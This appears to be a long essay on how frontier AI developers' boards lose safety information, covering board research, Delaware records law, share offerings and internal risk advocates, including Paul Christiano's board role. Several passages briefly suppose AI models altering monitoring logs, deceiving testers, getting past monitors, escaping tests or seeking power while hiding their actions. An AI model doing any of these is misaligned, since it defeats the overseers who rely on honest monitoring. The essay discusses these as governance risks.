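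Silence can mislead the chief executive as well as the board, so an executive who tells the board that the staff support a launch may sincerely believe it. *Set up for a Fall* used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors from 2001 to 2007 to study how flattery and agreement affect chief executives. Chief executives who received more of both were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Further analysis suggested that this could prolong the poor performance and eventually make their dismissal more likely.

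Morrison and Milliken recommend rewarding employees who report sensitive information and giving them a way to do it anonymously. If silence is already entrenched, they suggest bringing in new top managers. The first two measures work slowly because employees who have stopped trusting management tend to be cynical when it suddenly asks for their views. Replacing executives is faster, but the company loses people who understand its models, and Morrison and Milliken warn that managers hired from outside may be more distant from the staff.

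PwC's *Board effectiveness* urges the executives who meet the board most often to also pass on dissent from elsewhere in the company. This takes almost no extra resources, but it relies on executives to present criticism of their own plans.

### Directors who each think they are alone

A board can hear a warning and still fail to discuss it because each worried director assumes the others are satisfied. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for it by surveying outside directors (those not in management). The sample covered more than 200 medium-sized American public companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

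When a company was performing poorly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy. Directors who underestimated this were less likely to voice their own doubts, and their boards were less likely to change course. The problem was worse on boards where outside directors differed in sex, education and career background, and where few of them were friends.

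That last finding surprised Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist, because people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. It also creates a dilemma for AI companies. A board with a biologist, a security expert and a banker can examine a model from more angles than a board of bankers, but its members may find it harder to guess what the others think.

The study examined business strategy at companies whose results were already visibly poor. Directors overseeing a dangerous model may have no falling share price to confirm their suspicions, so they probably have even less idea whether other directors share them. The study also relied on directors' reports of their own beliefs, and boards whose members are friends may have other qualities that lead them to talk openly.

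Most of a board can be worried about a risk and still stay silent. Suppose five of seven directors doubt that a model is safe, and each will speak only if at least two colleagues seem to agree. Each guesses that only one does, so nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as confirmation. If the chair had asked everyone to write down their concerns beforehand and then read them out, all five would have learned that they had enough support to speak.

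Westphal recommends both this kind of anonymous exercise and teaching directors to recognize pluralistic ignorance. But on a board of seven, the wording of a note may reveal its author. Colleagues also can't question an anonymous critic, and the notes may become evidence in a lawsuit.

Having directors cast their final votes openly may help a board decide well. In Malenko's mathematical model of board discussions, some pressures that seem harmful can improve decisions by encouraging directors to share what they know. For example, a director who dislikes being outvoted in public has a reason to persuade colleagues before the vote. A board could still collect concerns anonymously first and vote openly later.

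Stock exchange rules require independent directors to meet regularly without management, which gives them a chance to discover shared doubts. But directors can be too polite to speak candidly even in those meetings. PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025) reports that 55% of directors surveyed said at least one colleague should be replaced, the highest share in the survey's history. It lists collegiality and discomfort with hard conversations among the barriers to acting on this.

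Speaking up can also damage a board. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a Denver charity whose board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange that most members privately opposed. When one member, Mary Seawell, objected, several others quickly agreed with her. The quarrel that followed began the charity's decline. A frontier developer's board may reasonably fear a public split, but if it avoids one by approving a dangerous model, people outside the company bear the risk.

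### Why a chief executive may tell a stricter board less

In Adams and Ferreira's 2007 model of a board that both advises and judges its chief executive, tougher oversight can backfire. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

1. If the chief executive shares what they know, the board gives better advice. Let *A* be the value of that improvement to the chief executive.
2. An informed board can also see where management's plan departs from what directors want, so it is more likely to step in. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that an informed board overrules the chief executive, *q*ᵤ the chance that an uninformed one does, and *L* the chief executive's loss when it happens.
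3. The chief executive shares the information only if *A* > *L* × (*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵤ).
4. A stricter board steps in more often, but mainly when it is informed, because directors who know little cannot tell what to overrule. The right-hand side therefore grows as the board becomes stricter, while *A* stays the same.
5. Beyond some level of strictness, the chief executive stops sharing.

Suppose the chief executive gains *A* = 10 from sharing information with the board and loses *L* = 50 if overruled. A friendly board overrules the chief executive 15% of the time if informed and 5% if not. Sharing raises the expected loss by 50 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 5, which is less than 10, so the chief executive shares the information. A strict board overrules 40% of the time if informed and 10% if not. Sharing now raises the expected loss by 50 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 15, so the chief executive withholds the information.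 The strict board overrules the chief executive 10% of the time, compared with 15% for the friendly board, so making the board stricter has weakened oversight.

The result holds only if the chief executive controls the information, values the board's advice, and wants something different from the directors, and if the board cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns to overrule management. If the chief executive expects no useful advice, *A* is zero, and they have no reason to volunteer anything to a board that might act on it. A safety committee whose members know little about AI may be close to this situation, because the chief executive mainly needs its approval.

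Mandatory reporting removes the chief executive's reason for hiding test results. If an external assessor sends the results to the committee anyway, the directors are equally informed whether or not the chief executive mentions them, so the difference between *q*ᵢ and *q*ᵤ disappears. A stricter board is then simply better at acting on the results. This supports giving directors direct access to assessors, internal auditors and staff reports before making the board stricter.

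Required reports, however, contain only what someone thought to require. They will not include a chief executive's hunch that the tests are missing something, and a company can avoid reporting an alarming result by not running the test. At OpenAI, for example, the chair of the safety committee receives the same information as the company's directors, but executives who dislike the chair's scrutiny could limit what the chair learns by telling the directors less.

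Evidence from real boards fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed companies in Sweden and received 628 replies. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed and more active in discussions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. But chief executives may seek advice from directors who are already well informed. On average, directors agreed that management gave them enough information. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could not know what management had left out.

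Adams also cites research by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who found that companies performed worse after adding outside directors when information about the company was hard to acquire. Frontier AI is about as hard to understand as any business. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) presents a model in which chief executives may entrench themselves by choosing complex projects that outsiders find hard to judge. AI developers have better reasons than entrenchment to build complex systems, but the complexity still increases their executives' advantage over outside directors.

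Adams and Ferreira's remedy, a friendlier board, has a serious drawback when the danger falls on the public, because their model evaluates a board by what it does for shareholders. A friendly board that hears everything and rarely objects might serve shareholders best while approving AI models that endanger everyone else. One group could give advice and another exercise control, but the advisers would then have to keep some of their knowledge from the people with the power to stop a release.

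### Minutes, privilege and the fear of a lawsuit

Directors and executives may avoid discussing a danger frankly because a shareholder's lawyer could later read what they said. The minutes of a board meeting usually record who attended, which papers the directors received and what they decided, but seldom attribute remarks to individuals. Even so, a sentence such as "the head of safety warned that the model might deceive its testers" would help anyone suing over a disaster. Larcker and colleagues expect that AI monitoring tools will produce many more red flags, and that boards will have to consider how to avoid creating records that add to their own liability.

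Legal privilege offers some protection by keeping confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court when their purpose is legal advice. A company might therefore want safety concerns to go through its lawyers first. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so emailing a failed test result to a lawyer doesn't make the result secret. Courts can also let shareholders see privileged documents for "good cause", as JD Supra's *Responding to Stockholder Inspection Demands* explains. Overusing privilege also harms safety, because fewer engineers and directors see the warnings.

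Shareholders in a Delaware company can inspect its records under Section 220 of the state's corporation law, and they often do so before suing. Courts had gradually extended this right from formal documents to emails and text messages, some of them many years old, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) describes a 2019 case about the software company Palantir, in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed access to emails when formal records were not enough for the shareholder's purpose. A company that kept good minutes could therefore usually keep its emails private.

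Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Under the current statute, as published by Counsel Stack, a shareholder can normally inspect records such as board and committee minutes, papers given to directors in connection with their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder must act in good faith, describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. The company can black out unrelated passages.

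Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that a court can order more in only two situations. If the company has no minutes or certain other basic records, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21’s Amended Books and Records* reports that this means documents from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things. Otherwise, the shareholder must show a compelling need for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

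The second test is hard to meet. In August 2026, shareholders of the software company Dayforce persuaded a magistrate that the board's handling of a merger deserved investigation. The minutes differed from what the company had told shareholders, and the directors appeared to have held private sessions without separate minutes. The magistrate still refused access to informal records, according to Duane Morris' *Another "Minute About Minutes"* (2026). Wright (2025) describes a case, *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, in which a shareholder got nearly everything he wanted, but only after the company failed to defend itself and the magistrate had to accept his allegations as true.

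Leaks to journalists can still help shareholders obtain company records. In March 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court held that sufficiently reliable hearsay can support a demand for records, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). Skadden's *Hindsight Is 2020* (2026) describes a case in which a magistrate allowed access to informal board materials because an article in *The New York Times* contradicted the minutes. Minutes that leave out a dispute may therefore attract more scrutiny if someone talks to a reporter.

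The 2025 change makes it safer to be frank in emails than in minutes. That might encourage executives to write honestly to one another, but it also gives a board reason to keep its formal record bland and argue elsewhere. New directors, auditors and absent colleagues would then read only the bland version. The emails may not stay protected either, because a shareholder whose lawsuit goes forward can still seek them under the ordinary rules of litigation, which the statute leaves unchanged.

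An empty record can support a claim that directors failed in their oversight, as it did in the Blue Bell suit, and so can a recorded warning that nobody answered. Directors are in the strongest position when the minutes show that they heard the warning and acted on it.

Good records have helped establish what a board did. In *NCP v. Odfjell*, another August 2026 ruling that Duane Morris describes, board members disagreed about whether they had discussed a matter. The judge concluded that they had, because it was on the agenda and in the slides, and the two-day meeting had not been rushed.

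Minutes can be short and still useful if they record the warning, who raised it, what the directors asked for, and who must respond by when, without transcribing the argument. But if the deadline passes without action, the company will have documented its own neglect. Boards also need rules for AI tools that summarize meetings. Bafus, Bell and Grasso warn in *AI in the Boardroom* that a lawsuit may force a company to disclose the data these tools keep.

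### Competition, secrecy and share offerings

When someone raises a doubt just before a launch, anyone in the company can estimate the revenue that a month's delay would lose, but nobody can point to an accident that the delay prevented. Employees who own shares also know that raising a concern may cost their colleagues money. Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be more common where competition is intense and resources are shrinking. Frontier developers face intense competition but not shrinking resources, since investors have given them enormous sums.

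A developer can reduce the pressure by deciding what evidence it needs for a release before it sets the release date, and by not tying executives' bonuses to that date. A rival without these rules may launch first and take customers. Directors who adopt the rules have to accept that possible loss in advance, because accepting it will be much harder in the week of a launch.

Secrecy limits who can take part in the discussion. Developers restrict details of unreleased models to keep rivals from copying the models and thieves from stealing them. But a researcher without access to another team's results can't tell that both teams have found the same fault. Some directors run companies that buy AI models, which gives executives a respectable reason to withhold details from those directors.

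Section 220 lets any director of a Delaware company examine its records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it must prove that the purpose is improper. This right is much stronger than the one shareholders have. A director who suspects that a summary left something out can ask for the original test report. But using the right against an unwilling chief executive may destroy the trust that voluntary disclosure depends on. The right also covers only records, not conversations, and a director needs to know enough to choose which records to request.

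US securities rules restrict what a company can say publicly before and during a share offering, because regulators could treat some statements as an attempt to sell shares outside the official prospectus. Lawyers therefore tell executives and staff to say little in public, usually until a few weeks after trading starts. Once listed, a company generally cannot give important unpublished information to selected investors without also making it public. Employees who know such information cannot trade on it, which gives companies another reason to limit how many people know it.

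None of these rules stops an employee from warning the board, but staff who have been told for months to be careful with their words may be careful inside the company too. An executive may also hesitate to write in a board paper that a model could cause a catastrophe, because lawyers will then ask whether the prospectus needs to include the warning.

A share offering also gives directors a strong reason to ask questions. Investors can sue them over serious errors or omissions in the prospectus, and a director's main defense is having made a reasonable investigation. The months before an offering are therefore a good time to demand the full test results. Outsiders can also raise concerns during this period. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

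Companies can limit the chilling effect by telling staff plainly that the rules concern public statements and trading, and that employees may still report dangers to directors and regulators. Giving this instruction costs little money, but lawyers must take the time to define clearly what the rules cover, and some employees won't trust the instruction.

### Risks that nobody can price

Directors are used to comparing sums of money, but experts can disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe because there are no past ones to learn from.

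Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and a delay that prevents it would cost $2 billion. One expert estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $100 million and the company should release the model. Another estimates it at 1 in 100, so the expected harm is $10 billion and the company should wait. A chart that labels the risk "unlikely but severe" is consistent with both estimates.

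Averaging the two experts' probabilities can favor either waiting or release, depending on the method. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected harm of about $5 billion and favors waiting. But an analyst might prefer the geometric mean, which is equally far from both in proportion. That is 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected harm of $1 billion and favors releasing the model. Whoever prepares the board paper can change the answer with a technical choice that few directors would notice.

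Uncertainty about long-term AI risk discourages people from speaking about it. A product manager can defend a sales forecast with last year's figures, but a safety researcher may have only an argument and a few strange test results. When the audience expects numbers, the researcher may seem less competent, or may invent a precise figure to be taken seriously.

Boards could ask for the range of estimates, why the experts disagree, and what evidence would change each expert's mind. Directors would then see that the estimates differ by a factor of 100, which is more useful than a misleading average. But this requires longer papers and meetings, and executives who want to launch can always call the higher estimate speculation. A wide range also makes it easy to postpone a decision by commissioning another study while the model remains in use.

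### What procedure can fix

Some of these obstacles would still cause information to get lost even if everyone in the company wanted the same outcome. Kind colleagues would soften bad news, worried directors would misjudge one another, and experts would disagree about probabilities. Direct questions, anonymous notes and honest probability ranges can help with all of these and take only modest effort.

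In other cases, people stay silent because they benefit from it. A chief executive who withholds a test result keeps control of the launch, and a director who prefers minutes with little detail hopes to avoid blame. Procedures can make this harder by giving the board other sources of information, but people with a reason to hide information will look for gaps in the new rules. The board then has to change their incentives, through pay or the threat of dismissal.

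Even if everyone were completely honest about risk, the interests of shareholders and the public could still conflict. Suppose everyone agrees that the same $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. A delay would cost them $2 billion, so they would rather release the model. The expected harm to everyone is $10 billion, so the public would rather wait. The directors of a public benefit corporation may take the other $9 billion into account, but no reporting system can make them.

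## The internal advocate who asks "what if"

An internal advocate is someone inside a company who repeatedly raises neglected risks with its leaders. Tests and reports cover dangers that somebody has already thought to measure, and the advocate asks about the rest, usually through what-if questions. The advocate describes a specific future event and asks what the company would know, decide and do if it happened.

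For example, an advocate might ask directors to imagine that, a week after launch, an engineer finds a model altering the logs that staff use to monitor it. Who would hear about it first? Could that person switch the model off without permission? When would the board find out? A general warning that AI is dangerous gives directors nothing to act on, but if nobody can answer these questions, the directors have found a gap they can close.

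### How the role differs from similar ones

The table compares the advocate with five other people who may bring a board bad news.

| Role | Purpose | Answers to | How others can silence the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal advocate | Keeps raising risks that leaders neglect | The board, or often an executive | Keep the question off the agenda, or listen politely and do nothing |
| Devil's advocate | Argues against a proposal because someone assigned the job | Whoever runs the meeting | Stop assigning the job, or dismiss the argument as an act |
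| Authentic dissenter | Argues against a proposal because they think it wrong | Their usual boss, if they have one | Exclude them from meetings, or deny them promotion |
| Chief risk officer | Tracks and challenges the risks the company takes | The chief executive, and sometimes a board committee | Cut the officer's staff, standing or access to data |
| Safety tester | Measures what a particular model does | A research or safety manager | Narrow the tests, or soften the summary |
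| Whistleblower | Reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of managers | Nobody, when acting in this role | Retaliate, or threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement |

One person can hold several of these roles. A tester who keeps asking directors about a result that a manager played down has become an internal advocate, and would become a whistleblower by taking the result to a regulator. A whistleblower usually acts after normal reporting channels have failed, whereas an internal advocate tries to make them work before anything goes wrong. Unlike a devil's advocate, who can stop when the meeting ends, an internal advocate comes back the next month to ask what the company has done.

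### The case for having one

The argument for an internal advocate has three premises:

- Boards neglect unfamiliar risks.
- A persistent questioner improves a board's decisions.
- The board goes on listening to the questioner.

Past disasters support the first premise. BP's directors received expert reports on refineries while a different danger grew in its wells, and Blue Bell's directors allegedly had no regular discussion of food safety. These cases show that boards can miss a serious danger, but they don't show how often this happens, because investigators study boards after disasters and rarely report on neglected risks that came to nothing.

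Directors of frontier developers know that AI might be catastrophic, but they can still overlook specific ways it could go wrong. For example, before the attack on Hugging Face, asking "What if a model escapes from a test?" could have shown that it was unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee had the power to halt testing.

### Experiments with assigned critics

Research on the second premise began with people assigned to disagree. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups of MBA students a business case and asked them to recommend a strategy. Some groups looked for a consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan, the other half attacked it, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept it. Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also offer a rival plan based on contrary assumptions.

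Judges rated the recommendations from the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups higher than those from the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to work together again.

Charles Schwenk pooled the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. People who received an expert's recommendation and a devil's advocate's criticism of it did better than people who received only the recommendation. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear. Directors who read a paper that recommends a launch and includes no criticism are in much the same position as the people who received only the expert's recommendation.

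Practice seems to make criticism more useful and less unpleasant. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Groups with assigned critics again made better decisions than consensus groups but accepted those decisions less readily. As the managers gained experience with their method, they made better decisions in less time and reacted to the process more favorably. A board that drops the devil's advocate after one unpleasant try may be giving up too early.

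The finding about satisfaction is shaky. In *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991), 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers played a computerized business game. They were more satisfied with both critical methods than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. Groups using dialectical inquiry also invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. But investing more is not always wiser, and only two groups of managers used each method.

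### When the critic means it

An assigned critic may be better than none but still a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared the two in a pair of experiments published in 2001. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer about an injury lawsuit. They had to choose compensation from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and all of them favored less than $150,000. The experimenters wrote the messages that participants believed came from the others. Some participants saw everyone agree with them, while others saw one person argue for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter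 had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the lawsuit. Those who had faced a sincere opponent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held. An assigned critic could therefore leave directors more confident in a bad plan.

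The second experiment tested whether people reacted this way because they didn't know what the devil's advocate believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing objections from a script. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In three others the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of the script, or knew it matched. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

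Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate, which did not differ significantly from one another. Asking the critic to play a part removed the benefit, even when everyone knew that the critic believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is acting, partly because they can't change an actor's mind.

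These results are compatible with those of Schweiger and his colleagues, who compared assigned critics with no critics. They also required planners to revise each plan until the critics accepted it, while Nemeth's participants could ignore the objections. A company that has nobody who sincerely opposes a launch might still gain from a devil's advocate if it requires the launch team to answer the objections.

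Neither of Nemeth's experiments had a correct answer, so they measured how people thought, not whether they decided well. To test decision quality, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member held different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member preferred the right candidate from the start.

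An advocate can thus be useful even when wrong. A director who finds a what-if question far-fetched may still have to look up a fact that nobody had mentioned. A lone objector also makes it easier for others to object. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth observes that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger "liberates people" even when mistaken. If several directors privately doubt a plan, an advocate who speaks first may prompt them to voice their objections.

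### How far the experiments apply to boards

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the previous fifty years and reports that the groups in the experiments were mostly students. Students can resemble directors in that they read a file prepared by someone else, have limited time and tend to settle on the first plan that most of them like. But they usually meet as equals, have little to lose and don't have to live with the decision. Fjermestad also notes that leadership was missing from the experiments. A board has a chair and often includes the chief executive, and a director who embarrasses either of them has to keep working with them.

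Working adults seem to respond to sincere dissent much as students do. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. People who have settled on a choice tend to look for information that supports it. Real disagreement within a group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, apparently because it made members less sure of themselves.

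Assigning a devil's advocate can still help when people already disagree. People often put more money into a losing option to justify what they have already spent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups showed less of this tendency when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. On a board, the assignment might give a worried director permission to say what they already think.

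Research on real executives is much less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles about top managers who disagreed over their company's strategy. Such disagreement was associated with worse decisions and worse company performance. Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes* attributes this to executives coming to distrust one another and then sharing less information. For example, a marketing director might withhold facts that would help a rival in operations.

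Poor performance might cause some of the disagreement, since executives have more to argue about when a company is failing. The studies also concern rival visions for the whole company, which go much deeper than a question about a single risk. But an advocate who thinks a frontier developer should stop building stronger models has a rival vision, and colleagues may respond by telling the advocate less.

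How the advocate raises a concern probably matters too. Lindred Greer and her colleagues studied 120 teams formed from 571 business students in India, along with 41 existing teams. According to Stanford GSB (2015), they concluded that a team benefits when one person or a small minority notices a disagreement and raises it without confrontation. Greer calls this person a devil's advocate, but someone who really sees a problem is closer to Nemeth's authentic dissenter.

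The evidence for the second premise is therefore fairly good when the questioner is sincere and the group has to respond. But it comes mainly from small groups that met briefly, so it is weak evidence about a person who raises the same subject with the same directors for years.

### Getting a risk onto the agenda

An advocate has to win directors' attention before a question can improve a decision. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford analyzed how staff do this. Leaders can attend to only a few of a company's many issues, so middle managers compete to have theirs noticed, which Dutton and Ashford call issue selling. The article builds a theory from earlier research and does not test which tactics work, but it describes choices an advocate at an AI company would face.

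Framing is how the advocate describes the issue. Leaders are more likely to take up an issue if they can see how it affects the company's strategy and what they could do about it. An advocate might therefore present a weakness in monitoring as a threat to next year's sales to banks. But directors may then solve only the commercial problem, perhaps by reassuring the banks. Boeing's directors allegedly made a similar mistake when they treated a fatal crash as a public relations problem.

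A concern looks less like one employee's obsession when colleagues support it. If the head of security and a respected engineer also sign the employee's question, an executive will find it harder to dismiss, and the three of them share the risk of raising it. But each ally may want changes. A warning that the model may be deceiving its testers could become a request for a larger testing budget by the time a product manager agrees to sign.

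The best time to raise a risk is usually before executives commit to a launch date, when a delay is easiest. People are also more receptive for a few weeks after an incident at another company. It helps to have the question, the evidence and a modest request ready beforehand, because an advocate who starts writing after the incident may finish when attention has moved on.

An advocate's job is to raise unfamiliar risks, which are the hardest to find evidence for because they have no history. A small demonstration can substitute for that history. If an advocate worries that a model could get past a monitor, a tester might spend a day trying to get it to do so. A failed attempt is useful too, and an advocate who reports it honestly will have more credibility next time.

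An employee who raises an issue may gain influence if leaders come to value the issue, but may lose influence if they find it irrelevant or irritating. Dutton and Ashford expect people to consider this before they speak. An employee may therefore save their influence for a more important warning, and keep putting off speaking until it is too late.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in late 2004. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for doing the job properly. HBOS had come close to collapse a few months earlier, and its rival Lloyds TSB had taken it over with government support.

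Moore said he had told the board that HBOS should slow down and that its sales culture was out of balance with its systems and controls. He said the finance director kept this warning from being properly recorded in the minutes, and that the person who took over responsibility for risk came from sales and had never been a risk manager. Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal, which HBOS settled on terms that prevented him from speaking publicly.

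HBOS rejected his account. It said it had taken his allegations seriously when he made them and had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. According to the bank, KPMG found them without merit. Moore objected that KPMG was the bank's own auditor and so had a reason not to offend it. Crosby also denied the allegations, but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator soon after they became public.

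The bank's later failure only partly vindicates Moore's warning, and it does not settle why he lost his job. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that HBOS had grown recklessly and that its central risk function was weak, which fits what he said. But most of the losses came from corporate loans, lending abroad and financial investments, while Moore had concentrated on how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, so HBOS might still have failed even if the directors had fixed everything he complained of.

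Moore could speak to the board directly, but that did not protect him. If his account is right, the chief executive could still remove him, and directors who joined later would not have found his full warning in the minutes.

### The tolerated dissenters of the Johnson administration

Leaders can also neutralize an advocate by giving the person a regular hearing and then proceeding as planned. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the State Department and the White House under President Lyndon Johnson, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against expanding the war in Vietnam. His colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and regularly invited him to state his case. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having heard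 the case for peace. The war continued to grow, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam.

Thomson called this process the domestication of dissenters. President Johnson is said to have greeted Bill Moyers, one of his closest aides and another doubter, at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The joke gave Moyers an accepted role as a dissenter, but it also made his argument seem predictable, so others could ignore it before he spoke.

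Ball meant what he said. He later wrote that Johnson had called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his objections would not think the administration was divided. Ball was like the accomplice in Nemeth's second experiment who agreed with the script but had been asked to play a part, and whose objections did no more good than those of someone who disagreed with it.

Ball may simply have lost the argument, as any adviser can. Johnson read his memoranda and questioned him at length in July 1965, while deciding whether to send many more troops. Most of the other senior advisers disagreed with Ball, and Johnson feared the political cost of losing a war. But a board can test whether it has domesticated its own advocate by looking for questions from that person that led to a new test, a changed plan or a later launch date. If several years of questions have produced none of these,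 the advocate's presence should not reassure directors.

Thomson also explained why officials with doubts stayed and said less than they believed. They kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence on the next, a pattern he called the effectiveness trap. An AI researcher with a seat in important meetings has the same reason to hold back.

### Paul Christiano on OpenAI's board

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he is to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" and said that people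 who challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance.

Christiano joined the OpenAI board on September 9, 2026, and published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* the same day. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level", meaning the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

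Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do all AI research, and that six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. He also argued that because developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, the agents might seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had made this concern more than theoretical. He joined because he believed OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular.

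By November, he was more worried. He said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because thieves could steal the results. He said that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing security would take months, possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared his view, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

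Christiano has advantages that Moore and Ball lacked. He does not work for OpenAI's chief executive, he can judge technical evidence himself, and he votes on a committee that can halt a release. His public statements also suggest he has not yet fallen into the effectiveness trap.

Christiano could still become a tolerated dissenter. He has only one vote on the committee, and OpenAI can point to his appointment as evidence that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, whatever the committee decides. The committee meets in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has changed any decision. He suggested a better test himself, writing that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

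### Wrong for years, then right once

An advocate who worries about rare disasters will usually seem to be wrong. Suppose an advocate says that a certain kind of accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, and this is exactly right. The chance that ten years pass without an accident is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The advocate therefore has a 60% chance of looking like an alarmist for the whole decade. Now suppose that a skeptical executive puts the risk at 0.5% a year. If the executive is right, the chance of ten quiet years is about 0.95. A board that began by giving each of them an even chance of being right should now favor the executive, but only modestly:

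0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Weighting the two estimates by how likely each is to be right, the board should still put the risk at about 2.2% a year. Ten years of false alarms have reduced its estimate by about a fifth from the starting average of 2.75%. In practice, hearing the same warning for ten years would probably reduce the board's attention by far more.

Whether the board should act depends on what the advocate asks for. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a yearly check costing $1 million would prevent one accident in ten. If the yearly risk of an accident is 2.2%, the check saves an average of $2.2 million a year, so it is worth having even if it finds nothing for decades. At the same risk, abandoning a product that earns $100 million a year would not be worth it. Advice to run cheap checks can therefore be wrong much more often than advice to abandon products and still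 be worth following.

Directors can also make the opposite mistake of treating one correct prediction as proof of good judgment. Someone who predicts a disaster every year will eventually be right if disasters happen at all. Directors should ask advocates what they expect to see before a disaster, such as models hiding their actions more often in tests or intruders reaching secret code. Directors can check these predictions within months. If the predicted signs repeatedly fail to appear, the advocate deserves less attention, even though the disaster remains possible.

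Frontier AI makes patience with an internal advocate harder to justify to a board, but also more necessary. If Christiano's September estimate was correct, there was a 96% chance of no catastrophe in the following year, so a year without one would do little to show whether he or someone who saw no danger was right. Directors also cannot wait for one of the advocate's warnings to come true before taking them seriously, because the loss he describes would be permanent.

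### What the role needs

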